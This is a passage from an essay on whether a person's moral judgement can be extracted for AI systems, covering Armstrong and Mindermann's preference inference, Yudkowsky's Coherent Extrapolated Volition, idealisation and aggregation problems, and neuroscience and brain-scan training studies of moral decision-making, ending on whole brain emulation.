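Armstrong and Mindermann consider this reply in an appendix, using a game of poker. Alice has a very strong hand, a full house of kings and tens. Only one hand that Bob could hold would beat it, and he is unlikely to have it, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands. Her call is consistent with two opposite aims. She may want to win Bob's money, and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds the better hand.

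Suppose Alice is a computer program. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards, and calls if that chance is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour, and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who could read the code would immediately see which version they had.

So a program's internal structure can show things its behaviour doesn't, but only if the reader knows what the parts stand for. A programmer has named one variable "chance of winning", and the reader trusts the name. An investigator studying a brain would have to find out what each pattern of activity stands for, which is a version of Kripke's problem about what fixes the rule someone follows. June Ku, who proposes reading values from a causal model of a brain, tries to choose among the possible interpretations partly by favouring those that make the person more rational.

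Armstrong later tried to turn this reply into a method. He discussed his research agenda on the Future of Life Institute podcast *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). It begins with *partial preferences*, which are comparisons a person makes in their mental model between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor. For example, the judge might think it worse if the man has to be hit than if he merely happens to be hit.

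The method would infer these preferences from how the judge would respond to short hypothetical questions, because a long discussion might create new ones. It would interpret her internal states by finding which things in the world they reliably vary with. For example, a state that was active whenever she thought someone was being used, and hardly ever otherwise, would count as representing someone being used. The method would then weight her partial preferences by their strength, extend them to cases she has not considered, and add them up. Her preferences about her own preferences would change the weights. If she wished that physical contact did not affect her verdicts, contact would count for less.

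This gets around the theorem because partial preferences are features of how a person thinks, not only of what they do. However, Armstrong acknowledges that treating them as what a person really wants is itself a normative assumption, which he chose rather than derived from facts about brains. He also concedes that current machine learning could not extend every preference to unfamiliar cases. For example, a preference for pleasant experiences gives little guidance about a strange physical system unless one can tell whether it has experiences.

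Even a clear brain scan might not settle whether a judgement reflects a person's values or a mistake. Suppose a scan confirmed that the judge, as Molly Crockett's theory suggests, stops thinking through Ned's plan at the point where the train hits the man. A designer might call this a fault in her planner, because she has ignored most of the consequences. She might accept every detail of the scan but reply that refusing to weigh what could be gained by running a man over is part of respecting him.

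The scan would still be useful. If it showed that she had misread the story, for example, nobody would need a theory of value to call her verdict a mistake. It would probably also rule out many explanations that fit her verdicts but not how she reaches them. But it could not provide a standard for deciding which ways of reaching verdicts are faulty.

### Asking a better-informed self

A designer could try to derive that standard from the judge instead of choosing it himself. He would count a verdict of hers as mistaken if an improved version of her would reject it. This approach, called *idealisation*, replaces a person's actual judgement with the one they would reach under better conditions.

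The best-known proposal of this kind for AI is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In its opening example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would satisfy his request but not what Yudkowsky calls his *volition*, which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

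Yudkowsky then extends the idea far beyond missing facts. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together" with other people. Each of these conditions could affect the judge's verdict on Ned:

- If she knew more, she would realise that a heavy man's body slows the train in the story.
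- If she thought faster, she might consider the five survivors before reaching a verdict, or notice that she treats similar cases differently.
- If she were more the person she wished she were, she might no longer be influenced by things she disowns, as some people disown the effect of physical contact.
- If she had grown up farther together with others, she would have heard their arguments about Ned, and they would have heard hers.

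Yudkowsky suggests the machine might take as input a complete readout of a person's brain state or an approximate model of their mind. It would add its own knowledge, such as where the diamond is, and work out what the person would want. He calls this procedure the *dynamic*, and at this point describes it only as "something complicated". He thought it was hopeless to try to write it as an ordinary program and expected a generally intelligent AI to carry it out.

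He started from brains because any moral view a person holds comes from their brain. If someone believes the principle of double effect is the whole of morality, an accurate extrapolation will include that belief and the arguments for it. If the arguments are so good that every open-minded person would accept them, the extrapolated people will accept them too. The designer therefore does not need to decide in advance whether the principle is right.

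The word "coherent" refers to agreement between people. Yudkowsky would have the machine act only where many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree and few strongly disagree. Strength of feeling and consistency count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. He would also require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

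He uses three measures to limit how much the machine should rely on the result. *Spread* is how unpredictable someone's extrapolated volition is, *muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. Fred would accept box B at once, so the distance is short. If the whole extrapolation became too chaotic, the machine should wait, ask a programmer or shut itself down safely rather than guess.

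In Yudkowsky's plan, the extrapolation would be an *initial dynamic*, used to work out what arrangement people would want and then replaced by whatever arrangement that was. He wanted designers to be able to recover from their own moral errors, which a fixed list of principles would not allow.

The proposal plausibly explains some mistakes, such as Fred's, and sets out an aim for harder cases. But it lacks a rule for choosing between candidates, which a method must have. Yudkowsky presented it as unfinished and wrote that he might abandon it within a year.

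### Which better self

Even a complete procedure would face a general objection to idealisation, that there are many ways to improve a person and they may lead to different values. Some of the most careful statements of this objection come from people attracted to idealisation.

The judge has feelings, habits, principles and half-formed opinions, some of which conflict, and the purpose of idealisation is to turn these into definite values. No part of her brain stores a list of values that a designer could leave alone while giving her more knowledge. He therefore has no earlier set of values against which to check whether he has improved her or merely changed her.

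Suppose he imagines two improved versions of the judge. One begins by spending a year with people whose lives depended on a difficult sacrifice, and the other begins with the families of people who were sacrificed. Each later hears everything the other has heard. They might still disagree about Ned, because what each learned first affected how she understood the rest. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order of two cases influenced which principle trained philosophers endorsed, which makes this more plausible. The evidence is limited, though, because an effect on answers given in one sitting might disappear after years of thought.

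The designer needs some basis for choosing between the two. Full information would correct mistakes like Fred's, but both women already have it, and knowing every fact about the five men and the one does not tell them how much weight to give to using someone as a means. A mind that could hold all the relevant facts at once might also be so unlike the judge's that she could not understand its conclusions. If it recommended something that seemed pointless to her, she could not tell whether it had seen something important or made a mistake.

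He could instead use whichever method of improvement the judge prefers now. But she may not have a definite preference, and she could be wrong about what would improve her. This choice also lets her opinions about methods override her opinions about cases. Suppose she wants her judgements to be consistent, and she can only make them so by giving up her verdict on Ned. She might reasonably decide that the verdict matters more to her than consistency.

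The designer can't choose a method for improving her by asking which one her improved self would prefer, because he has to know how to improve her before he can find out. Many methods would also produce a person who approves of the method used on her. Someone brainwashed by a cult might be grateful afterwards and recommend the same treatment to others.

One reply from defenders of idealisation is that if the judge thinks for long enough, the order in which she learned things may stop mattering, and every sensible way of improving her may lead to the same result. Nobody has shown that this would happen. Yudkowsky wrote that different starting definitions of volition might settle into different stable end points, or might all reach essentially the same one.

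Another reply is that some vagueness does no harm. People can identify a bald man without agreeing on how many hairs he may have. Similarly, all plausible improved versions of the judge would condemn killing the five men for fun, even if they disagreed about Ned. A designer could have the machine act only on what they agree about. This is sensible, and close to what Yudkowsky proposed for disagreements between people, but it gives no verdict on many of the cases for which the designer needed a standard of error.

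A third possibility is to improve her in small steps, each of which she approves in advance. She might first ask for a good night's sleep, then more time, then someone to point out her errors. The early steps are hard to object to, and at each one she would probably trust the next version of herself more than her current self. Later steps raise harder questions, such as which of her conflicting desires to strengthen, and over many small steps she could still end up with different values depending on her choices.

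Finally, one can treat the improved selves as advisers, rather than treating any of them as the definition of what a person values, and let the judge decide which to listen to. This avoids the circularity and is probably how people use such thought experiments. But it is less useful to a designer, because the judge has not yet made most of these decisions. The machine would have to ask her, or someone else would have to decide for her.

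Philosophers also dispute whether it makes sense to idealise a person's responses at all. A person reads a clock more reliably in good light than in the dark because there is a correct time to detect. But if a person's responses determine what is valuable, there seems to be no such fact that better conditions would help them detect. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, David Enoch challenges those who hold such views to explain why they privilege some responses over the ones people actually have. Dale Dorsey replies that the view that a person's good depends on their attitudes itself requires idealising those attitudes, though not in the way most of its supporters have done. Even if he is right that some form of idealisation is justified, one would still have to choose which form to use.

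Armstrong's agenda mostly aims to represent what a person wants at about the present time, with errors of fact removed, rather than what they would think after centuries of reflection. Armstrong worries that someone who reflected for that long might drift away from their original values without improving them. His method leaves less room for such drift, but it would also preserve prejudices that a few years of thought might have corrected.

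### Whose judgement, and how to combine several

Yudkowsky would extrapolate all of humanity, because the programmers who build the machine have no special right to decide for everyone else. Many people would accept this moral argument, but it moves the proposal away from extracting one person's judgement. He also wanted to model how people would influence one another as they grew up together. The judge's extrapolated verdict on Ned would then depend partly on whom she had argued with, and might differ from the one she would have reached by herself.

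In the web study by Hauser and colleagues, 56% of people judged Ned's act permissible. With opinion so evenly divided, Yudkowsky's machine would find no coherent volition about Ned unless extrapolation brought people closer to agreement or one side felt much more strongly than the other.

Once a designer has extracted several people's values, the obvious way to combine them is to weight each person's values by their intensity, add them together and maximise the total, as Armstrong suggests in his post on *combining individual preference utility functions*. Suppose the judge and her friend Ruth each score Ned's act −1, and a neighbour scores it +4. The total is +2, so the machine permits the act although two of the three people would forbid it.

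This depends on putting everyone's scores on the same scale. If the designer divides all of the neighbour's scores by four, the total becomes −1 and the machine forbids the act. The neighbour would make the same choices with either set of scores. The choice of scale therefore doesn't matter for one person, but it does when a designer adds several people's scores together, and records of their choices can't settle which scale to use. Brain measurements might show how strongly each person reacted, but someone would still have to decide whether people who react more strongly should have more influence.

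Armstrong also points out that many preferences are about other people, such as wanting everyone to follow one's religion or wanting strangers to have basic human rights. If the designer counts all such preferences, a large enough group could outweigh a few people's wish to live as they choose. Excluding them all would also discard the concern for strangers' rights. Armstrong has suggested excluding only preferences for harming others before combining the rest, which is attractive but adds a moral principle of the designer's own.

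Summing scores would also treat the judge's objection to Ned's act as something a large enough benefit could outweigh. If she thinks nobody may use a person this way, however many people want it, no finite score can represent her view. A designer could treat such objections as vetoes, but then a single person could block almost anything.

### What people judge and what is right

A designer could solve all these problems and still have a machine that does wrong, because the judge might value the wrong things even if he extracted her values perfectly.

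Armstrong and Mindermann connect their theorem with David Hume's observation that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. In their case, the facts are a person's behaviour and the "ought" is that person's reward function. Inferring what is right from the reward function requires a different assumption, about the authority of that person's values.

Armstrong accepts this limit in his agenda. If a man dislikes a group of people because he has false beliefs about them, the method would correct those beliefs and remove the preferences that depend on them. If he is simply cruel, it would accurately identify his preference for cruelty. Yudkowsky, by contrast, wanted an extrapolation to include moral growth, so that people could discover now which of their ordinary practices their descendants would condemn as people today condemn slavery.

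How much growth an extrapolation would produce depends on the person. A slave owner in 1800 might sincerely believe that he was doing nothing wrong. Some of his beliefs about the people he owned would be false, and if he knew what their lives were like he might be horrified. But he might also learn all of this and not care. Philosophers who hold that value depends on a person's idealised attitudes would say that he then had no reason of his own to free anyone, although others had strong reasons to stop him. Moral realists, who hold that some moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes, would say that he was still mistaken despite his improved knowledge and reasoning.

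An experiment can test an extraction, but it can't settle this dispute. The designer can check whether the machine predicts the slave owner's verdict on a new case, but this won't show whether the verdict is right. If the machine predicts his verdict every time, the extraction has succeeded. That success is a good reason not to put the machine in charge of anything, because it would repeat his moral mistakes.

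## Measuring moral judgement in the brain

Armstrong's method for separating a person's values from their mistakes depends on reading their internal states as well as their behaviour. Neuroscientists already study people's brains during moral judgement. If a region stops working and a person's verdicts change, the region plays some part in producing them. A scan can reveal information that a region carries, such as whether a harm was deliberate, and can sometimes distinguish two strategies that lead to the same choice. These findings are not enough for an engineer who wants a machine to judge Ned as the judge does, and a few researchers have tried to get further by training machines on the scans themselves.

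### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex lies low in the front of the brain, near the midline. People with damage to it generally keep their intelligence and still know their society's moral rules, but they feel much less compassion, shame and guilt. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) studied such patients to test whether emotion helps to produce moral verdicts or only follows them. Scans of healthy people can't settle this, because an emotional region might become active only after the person reaches a verdict.

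The researchers found six patients with damage to this region on both sides of the brain, two from tumour surgery and four from a burst aneurysm. They compared these patients with 12 others whose damage had spared the regions thought to matter for emotion, and with 12 healthy people. Everyone answered questions about 50 scenarios. Eighteen had no moral content, and 11 were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as turning a runaway boxcar away from five people towards one. The other 21 were "personal" dilemmas, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. A separate group of ten people rated the acts in the personal dilemmas as much more emotional (5.9 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale).

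The six patients answered the non-moral and impersonal scenarios much as everyone else did. On the personal dilemmas, their odds of endorsing the act were 2.8 times those of the healthy people and 3.3 times those of the other patients. The whole difference came from 13 hard dilemmas, such as smothering one's baby to save a group of people. On these, the six patients' odds were 4.7 times those of the healthy people and 5.4 times those of the other patients. (If a healthy person had a 50% chance of endorsing an act, a patient with 4.7 times the odds would have an 82% chance.) On the eight easy dilemmas, such as abandoning one's baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, all six patients rejected the act, as almost everyone did, so the damage had not removed moral judgement in general. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that without the usual aversion to hurting someone, the patients relied on explicit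 rules, including one in favour of saving as many people as possible.

This paper studied only six patients, and Marc Hauser was a co-author, but the finding no longer depends on it. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, a study of people who have trouble identifying their own emotions, lists nine other papers reporting the same tendency in patients, including people with frontal head injuries or a form of dementia.

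It is less clear why the damage has this effect. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Patients with this damage refuse unfair offers more often than other people, which looks like too much emotion rather than too little. Koenigs and colleagues attribute the refusals to poorly controlled frustration. *The role of social cognition in decision making*, a review, concludes that a simple explanation based on altered emotion is inadequate, though it notes that the game involves real money and the dilemmas are hypothetical. A review of lesion studies, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, reports that these patients also tend to ignore intentions and judge by outcomes. It suggests that they have difficulty with anything beyond what they currently perceive,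 including future consequences and other people's intentions.

Damage to the hippocampus, a region best known for its role in memory, can shift verdicts the other way. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with hippocampal damage on both sides of the brain were less likely than healthy people to approve of sacrificing one person to save others. Skin measurements also showed that these patients were more emotionally aroused. Both regions therefore affect verdicts on sacrifice, but few people would conclude that one stores a rule for sacrificing people and the other a rule against it.

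A designer can also learn little from these studies about the judge's verdicts on Ned and Oscar. Koenigs and colleagues asked participants whether they *would* do something, not whether it was permissible. The personal dilemmas differ from the impersonal ones in many ways besides whether the harm is a means, so the results don't show how the damage would affect that distinction.

### Stimulating the right temporo-parietal junction

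Accidents and illnesses rarely damage exactly the region a researcher wants to study. In *transcranial magnetic stimulation*, a researcher holds a coil against a healthy person's head and uses magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt activity in the brain tissue beneath it. The right temporo-parietal junction, above and behind the right ear, is an obvious target because it is active when people think about what others believe or intend.

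Suppose a woman puts what she thinks is poison in her friend's coffee, but it is sugar, and the friend is fine. Most people condemn her for what she meant to do. *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation* (Young, Camprodon and colleagues, 2010) reports two experiments on cases like this. The researchers stimulated the right temporoparietal junction, a region of the brain, before people made their judgements in one experiment and during the judgements in the other. In both, people took less account of what the agent believed, and judged failed attempts at harm more permissible, than when the researchers stimulated a control site. Rebecca Saxe, one of the researchers, told MIT News that stimulation biases people's judgements without completely reversing them. She described moral judgement as a "hodgepodge" of competing judgements that feels like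 a single thing.

Later stimulation studies give less consistent results. Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues (2016), in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, point out that stimulating the junction sometimes mainly affects verdicts on failed attempts and sometimes mainly those on accidents. They suggest that the region may have more than one function, and that different methods may reveal different ones.

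Ye, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction*, used a weak electric current instead of magnetic pulses. According to the review *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, one arrangement of the electrodes reduced blame for failed attempts at harm, and the opposite arrangement increased blame for successful harms. Each arrangement stimulated both sides of the brain at once, so the effects might not come from the right side alone.

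Other experiments suggest that the region does more than track intentions. In *TMS affects moral judgment, showing the role of DLPFC and TPJ*, Jeurissen, Sack and colleagues (2014) found that disrupting it made people less willing to sacrifice one person for several in impersonal dilemmas, where nobody's intentions are in doubt. In *A causal role for right temporo-parietal junction in signaling moral conflict*, Obeso, Moisa and colleagues (2018) studied decisions about donating money and argued that the region signals conflict between moral and material values.

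Neuroscientists have recently begun to study how the junction interacts with other regions. *Rapid rTPJ-driven cortical interactions encode malicious intentions during implicit moral evaluation* (2026) combines magnetic stimulation with scalp recordings of electrical activity, and reports that rapid exchanges between the junction and other parts of the cortex encode malicious intentions. If that is right, recording only from the junction would miss part of the process.

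### Reading intentions from a scan

*Functional magnetic resonance imaging*, or fMRI, measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. It divides the brain into small blocks called *voxels*, each containing roughly a million neurons. *Decoding* means predicting what a person perceives, thinks or judges from a recording of their brain activity.

Koster-Hale, Saxe and colleagues (2013), in *Decoding moral judgments from neural representations of intentions*, scanned 53 people as they read stories about deliberate and accidental harm. In some, the reader's cousin has a peanut allergy, which the reader either knows about or doesn't. The researchers split each person's scans into two halves and averaged the activity patterns for each type of story within each half. If a region distinguishes accidents from deliberate harm, its pattern for deliberate harm in one half should resemble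 its pattern for deliberate harm in the other half more than its pattern for accidents.

The researchers checked four regions that are active when people think about other minds. Activity patterns were more similar for stories of the same type than for stories of different types only in the right temporo-parietal junction. The average similarity there was 0.96 for the same type and 0.81 for different types. These numbers are on a stretched scale that makes correlations easier to compare, and the ordinary correlations are about 0.74 and 0.67. The difference was reliable, but the patterns for the two types of story were still very much alike. The method doesn't measure how often a scan would reveal which type of story someone was reading.

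The finding held up in three experiments that used different stories, wordings and tasks. Among the 29 people for whom the researchers also had moral ratings, those with more distinct patterns rated deliberate and accidental harm further apart morally (a correlation of 0.6). This correlation makes it less likely that the scans merely picked up differences in wording.

What the pattern represents is less clear. It did not distinguish a failed poisoning from an innocent act, as it should if it represented bad intentions in general. *When minds matter for moral judgment* (Chakroff, Dungan and colleagues, 2015) found that the brain encodes intent for harmful acts such as assault but not for "impure" ones such as incest. Koster-Hale and colleagues describe the pattern as one input to moral judgement, not the judgement itself. It might not distinguish Ned from Oscar, since both men know that the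 man on the track will be hit.

In a fourth experiment, the researchers scanned 16 adults with autism and found no difference between the patterns for deliberate and accidental harm in any of the four regions. Yet these adults blamed people far more for deliberate harm than for accidents, with average ratings of 3.4 and 1.9 on a four-point scale. The comparison group gave 3.4 and 1.5. The brains of the adults with autism must have registered the difference, because it affected their verdicts, but the scans did not detect it.

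Failing to find something in a brain scan is therefore weak evidence that it isn't there. *Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior* (Zhu et al., 2025) examined how the harm a person has caused, and their responsibility for it, lead to guilt and shame and then to attempts to make up for the harm. A reviewer of the study warned that recordings from inside the skull might reveal separate signals for harm and responsibility that fMRI is too coarse to detect.

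### Different strategies behind the same choice

An investigator would learn more from a scan that showed how a person reaches a decision. *The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making* (Van Baar, Chang and Sanfey, 2019) came closer to this with a modified trust game. An investor gives money to the participant, the game multiplies it, and the participant decides how much to give back. The investor believes the multiplier is always four, but the participant knows it may be two, four or six.

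Suppose the investor sends all ten of her tokens and expects 20 back, which is half of what she thinks the participant received. A participant who hates to disappoint people returns 20 however much he actually received, a strategy the researchers call *guilt aversion*. A participant who wants both players to end up with the same amount returns half of what he actually received, which they call *inequity aversion*. A moral opportunist uses whichever principle costs him less.

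| Participant receives | Guilt-averse return | Inequity-averse return | Opportunist's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 60 | 20 | 30 | 20 |

If the participant receives 40, researchers cannot infer his strategy from his choice. But Dartmouth's *How Do We Make Moral Decisions?* (2019) reports different patterns of brain activity for guilt aversion and inequity aversion, even when both led to the same choice. Opportunists' brain activity switched between the two patterns as circumstances changed.

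This is the best evidence here that a scan can show something about a person's algorithm that a single choice does not. But the researchers had described guilt aversion and inequity aversion in advance, so the scans did not discover these strategies. The choices people made when they received 20 or 60 would also have distinguished the two without a scanner. A strategy that nobody had thought of would be much harder to find. Van Baar and colleagues have published their data and code, so other researchers can at least test other candidate strategies on the same scans.

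The judge's verdicts could never show whether she reasons forwards from the switch or backwards from the rescue. An investigator might look for signs of this in her brain, but would first have to write down both procedures.

### Why none of this yields the procedure

A brain region can be necessary for a verdict without containing any moral rule. Suppose the judge needs reading glasses, and her copies of the stories give people's intentions in small print. Without her glasses, she would be too lenient towards failed poisoners, much as people were after magnetic stimulation, but her verdicts on other stories would hardly change. The glasses would have a specific and repeatable effect on her moral judgement, even though they contain none of her principles.

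Decoding has the opposite problem, because a researcher may find information that the brain does not use. A powerful enough program could learn to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs using the activity of a person's retina, since the light reaching it contains the necessary information, but that would not show that the retina recognises cats. Koster-Hale and colleagues say that a sufficiently flexible decoder can find almost any feature in a region, so its success may reflect the program more than the brain. They therefore used a simple linear method. Information that such a method can read is also easier for the next group of neurons to use, though that doesn't prove that they use it.

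A researcher can test whether the brain uses a signal to make a moral judgement by changing the signal and seeing whether the judgement changes. This is why the studies of the right temporo-parietal junction are stronger evidence together. One found that activity in the region differs between deliberate and accidental harm, and another found that disrupting the region with magnetic pulses makes people give less weight to intentions. But the pulses disturb everything the region is doing, not only the pattern that the decoder found. The evidence would be convincing if changing that pattern alone made a person judge an accident as if it were deliberate.

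Even a signal that the brain does use would be only part of what the designer needs. The designer would also need to know how the person making the judgement uses it, such as how heavily a bad intention counts against saving five lives, and whether intention counts at all in stories about incest.

A decoder also needs brain activity as its input, so the judge would have to read each new story in the scanner. She could give her verdict herself at that point, which makes the decoder unnecessary. To give verdicts without her, a machine has to take the story as its input.

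### Training language models on moral-judgement scans

Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, tried training language models on brain scans. They used public scans connected with the work of Koster-Hale and colleagues, in which people had read short stories and rated how wrong the acts were. The models had already learned from text, and the team *fine-tuned* them, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. In some runs, a model learned to predict activity in 1,024 brain regions from the story the person was reading. In others, it learned the answers to commonsense questions from the ETHICS test, or learned from both the scans and the test.

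The researchers hoped to improve both the *brain score* and accuracy on ETHICS. The brain score measures how well a model's internal activity predicts brain activity in scans that the researchers held back, and a perfect score is 1. On ETHICS, guessing would get about half the answers right. The researchers did 450 training runs, and the table gives the averages.

| Model | Brain score before fine-tuning | Brain score after ETHICS and scans | Accuracy after ETHICS only | Accuracy after ETHICS and scans |
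|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | No figure | No figure | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| BERT-large | 0.217 | 0.213 | 59.2% | 62.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.173 | 0.156 | 79.0% | 80.6% |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 0.271 | 0.273 | 64.1% | 52.9% |

Neither brain scores nor performance on ETHICS reliably improved. The best model's brain score rose by only 0.002, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Adding scans seems to have slightly improved two models' results on ETHICS and greatly worsened another's, but results varied enormously from run to run. DeBERTa's average without scans comes from only three runs, the best of which reached 92%, so its apparent drop of 11 points may be chance.

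Another weakness of the brain scores is that they were apparently not specific to moral judgement. Karpov and colleagues included regions for vision as a control, since moral training shouldn't make a model more like the visual system. The models scored no better in the regions for language, moral reasoning or thinking about other minds than in the visual ones. Any resemblance to the brain might reflect something as simple as the timing of text appearing on a screen.

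The failure may have been due to too little data, and Karpov and colleagues call for more. In the first experiment by Koster-Hale and colleagues, each person read 60 stories in about 33 minutes of scanning, while the language model Delphi was trained on 1.75 million moral judgements. Brain scans of moral judgement are scarce because each story takes about half a minute of a volunteer's time in an expensive machine.

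The models were also old and small. The largest had 864 million parameters, and language models in use in 2026 are far larger and much better at understanding stories. Larger models in the study tended to have higher brain scores, so a current model might make better use of the scans. But it might also benefit less from them, because it would already have learned from text most of what the scans contain.

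A third possibility is that fMRI scans are too coarse to add anything to what people say and write. The experiment can't distinguish this from the other two explanations. But brain data has helped elsewhere, which suggests that the approach isn't hopeless. Karpov and colleagues cite a study in which training an image-recognition model on recordings from macaque monkeys made it more similar to human brains and harder to fool with altered images.

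Even a clear success would not have extracted any one person's moral algorithm, since the scans came from many people. A better test would give one model one person's verdicts and give another model the same verdicts plus that person's brain scans. If the second model predicted the person's verdicts on new stories more accurately, the scans would have added information that the verdicts alone did not provide.

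### Rewards from brain signals

In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (January 2026), Maël Donoso of the company Ouroboros Neurotechnologies proposed using brain data much more widely. Donoso argues that a person's actions all come from their brain activity, so the activity must contain at least as much information as the actions. Today's large models learn mostly from actions such as writing, speaking and rating answers, so they might learn things from brain recordings that people's actions leave out.

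Brain recordings are scarce and expensive, so Donoso would use them only for the training steps where they might help most. One of his two methods, *reinforcement learning from human brain*, is a counterpart to the training on human ratings that chatbot developers use now. He argues that those ratings capture only part of how people value things, and that signals from brain regions involved in valuation could supply some of the rest. The other method, *chain of thought from human brain*, is a counterpart to training on examples of step-by-step reasoning.

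Donoso's paper is theoretical, and the experiments it cites used brain recordings to improve programs for narrower tasks, such as recognising images or controlling a robot's movements. Other researchers have partly reconstructed sentences that people were imagining or trying to say. Donoso acknowledges that training models on brain signals for higher mental functions is largely unexplored. None of this work shows that a machine can learn moral values from brain signals. Karpov and colleagues ran the nearest test and did not find an improvement.

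The argument from information also has a gap, because a machine would learn from a recording of the brain, not from the brain itself. The judge's brain contains everything that leads her to press the button marked "forbidden", but an fMRI scan might give only a rough idea of which button she will press. The button press records her verdict exactly and is easy to collect. A brain recording is worth adding only if it reveals something else, such as how strongly she feels or how close she came to the opposite verdict. Even then, it would have to improve on measures that are easier to collect, such as the response times that gave some sign of hesitation in the kidney studies.

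A designer would also have to decide which brain signals count as reward. Suppose a strong negative signal appears when the judge imagines Frank pushing the man off the footbridge. It might reflect a value, a dislike of physical contact that some people reject on reflection, or a fear of heights. A machine that treated the signal as a reward would learn to avoid whatever caused it in all three cases. A designer who uses brain signals therefore still needs the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

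*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 research roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, considers fine-tuning AI systems on brain data as one of several ways neuroscience might make them safer. Another is to work out the brain's *loss functions*, the quantities its learning processes reduce. Knowing these might explain how people come to have values, which would help someone who wanted a machine to develop similar ones. But it would not directly give a designer the judge's values, because two people whose brains learn in the same way can grow up in different families and reach opposite verdicts on Ned.

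### Brain data and the six conditions

Brain researchers easily meet the condition on data because they have to state which machine they used, which regions they measured and what the person was reading. They are also good at designing studies that can fail. For example, Karpov and colleagues chose measures that could show their method didn't work, included a control, and reported that the method had failed.

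Studies differ in how they choose among candidate procedures. Van Baar and colleagues compared strategies they had already described, so their method can choose only among those. With a fine-tuned language model, training determines the procedure, as it does when a model learns from verdicts alone. The main reason to collect scans is that they could rule out some of the procedures that fit the judge's answers, if they carry information about how she reaches her verdicts.

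A decoder needs the judge's brain to respond to each story first, so it doesn't meet the condition on new cases. A language model trained on scans of her brain would meet it, at least formally, but nobody has shown that training on the scans would make its verdicts more like hers.

Whether the method meets the independence condition depends on who labels the data. Koster-Hale and colleagues already knew that the distinction between deliberate and accidental harm matters morally, and they sorted their stories by it before looking for a difference in the brain. A designer who didn't know that the judge distinguishes means from side effects would have no reason to sort stories by that distinction. He could instead use the judge's verdicts as labels, which would require no moral knowledge. But the decoder would then learn to recognise "forbidden" without revealing what led the judge to that verdict.

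Brain data help least with deciding which of the judge's verdicts are errors. Most people would discount a verdict she gave while a magnetic coil was disrupting her brain, because it isn't how she normally judges. But she might have a stroke and begin to approve of pushing the man off the footbridge. Two designers could then agree about which region she had lost and what it used to do, and still disagree about whether the damage had freed her from a bias or destroyed part of her moral sense.

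## Copying a person's judgement without understanding it

An investigator who studies the judge's brain has to know what to look for, and so far nobody does. Copying her whole brain would avoid this problem. If everything that leads her to judge Ned's act "forbidden" is in her brain, a complete copy contains it too, whether it is a rule, a store of learned values or a trained network. The copy would forbid what Ned does and permit what Oscar does, even if nobody knew why.

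Such a copy is a *whole brain emulation*, a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain would. The argument is very attractive because it requires no theory of moral judgement. But it depends on what the copy includes, and it is of little use unless someone can tell a good copy from a bad one.

### How much detail is enough

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original by any means, while an emulation gives them by going through the same internal causes and effects, at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation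 would either have the memory or report that it had none. By this standard, a program fitted to the judge's verdicts is a simulation, and designers should trust it less as cases become less like those it learned from.

To count as an emulation, a model must include nearly all of the brain's neurons, wired as they are in the real brain, have different types of cell, and work at the speed at which neurons fire. An accurate emulation may also need hormones, the supporting cells that surround neurons, the rules by which connections grow stronger or weaker, or even individual molecules. Experts disagree about this, and Zanichelli and colleagues think only experiments can settle it.

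A wiring diagram alone is almost certainly not enough. Electron microscope images show that one neuron connects to another, but reveal little about the chemistry that determines how strongly the first affects the second. An MIT researcher quoted by the McGovern Institute concludes that such a diagram doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. He would add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of activity throughout the animal as it behaves.

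At the other extreme, the copy needn't reproduce every nerve impulse, since the judge's own neurons never fire in exactly the same way twice. A sensible standard is that the copy should differ from her no more than she differs from herself from one day to another. In the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, people gave their own usual answer to one hard pair 86% of the time. A copy that gave the judge's usual answers about that often on similar pairs would meet this standard.

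This standard is harder to meet if the copy has to think for a long time. A small mistake in how the model's connections change with experience might have no visible effect on the first day but turn the copy into a different person after ten years.

### Her body and surroundings

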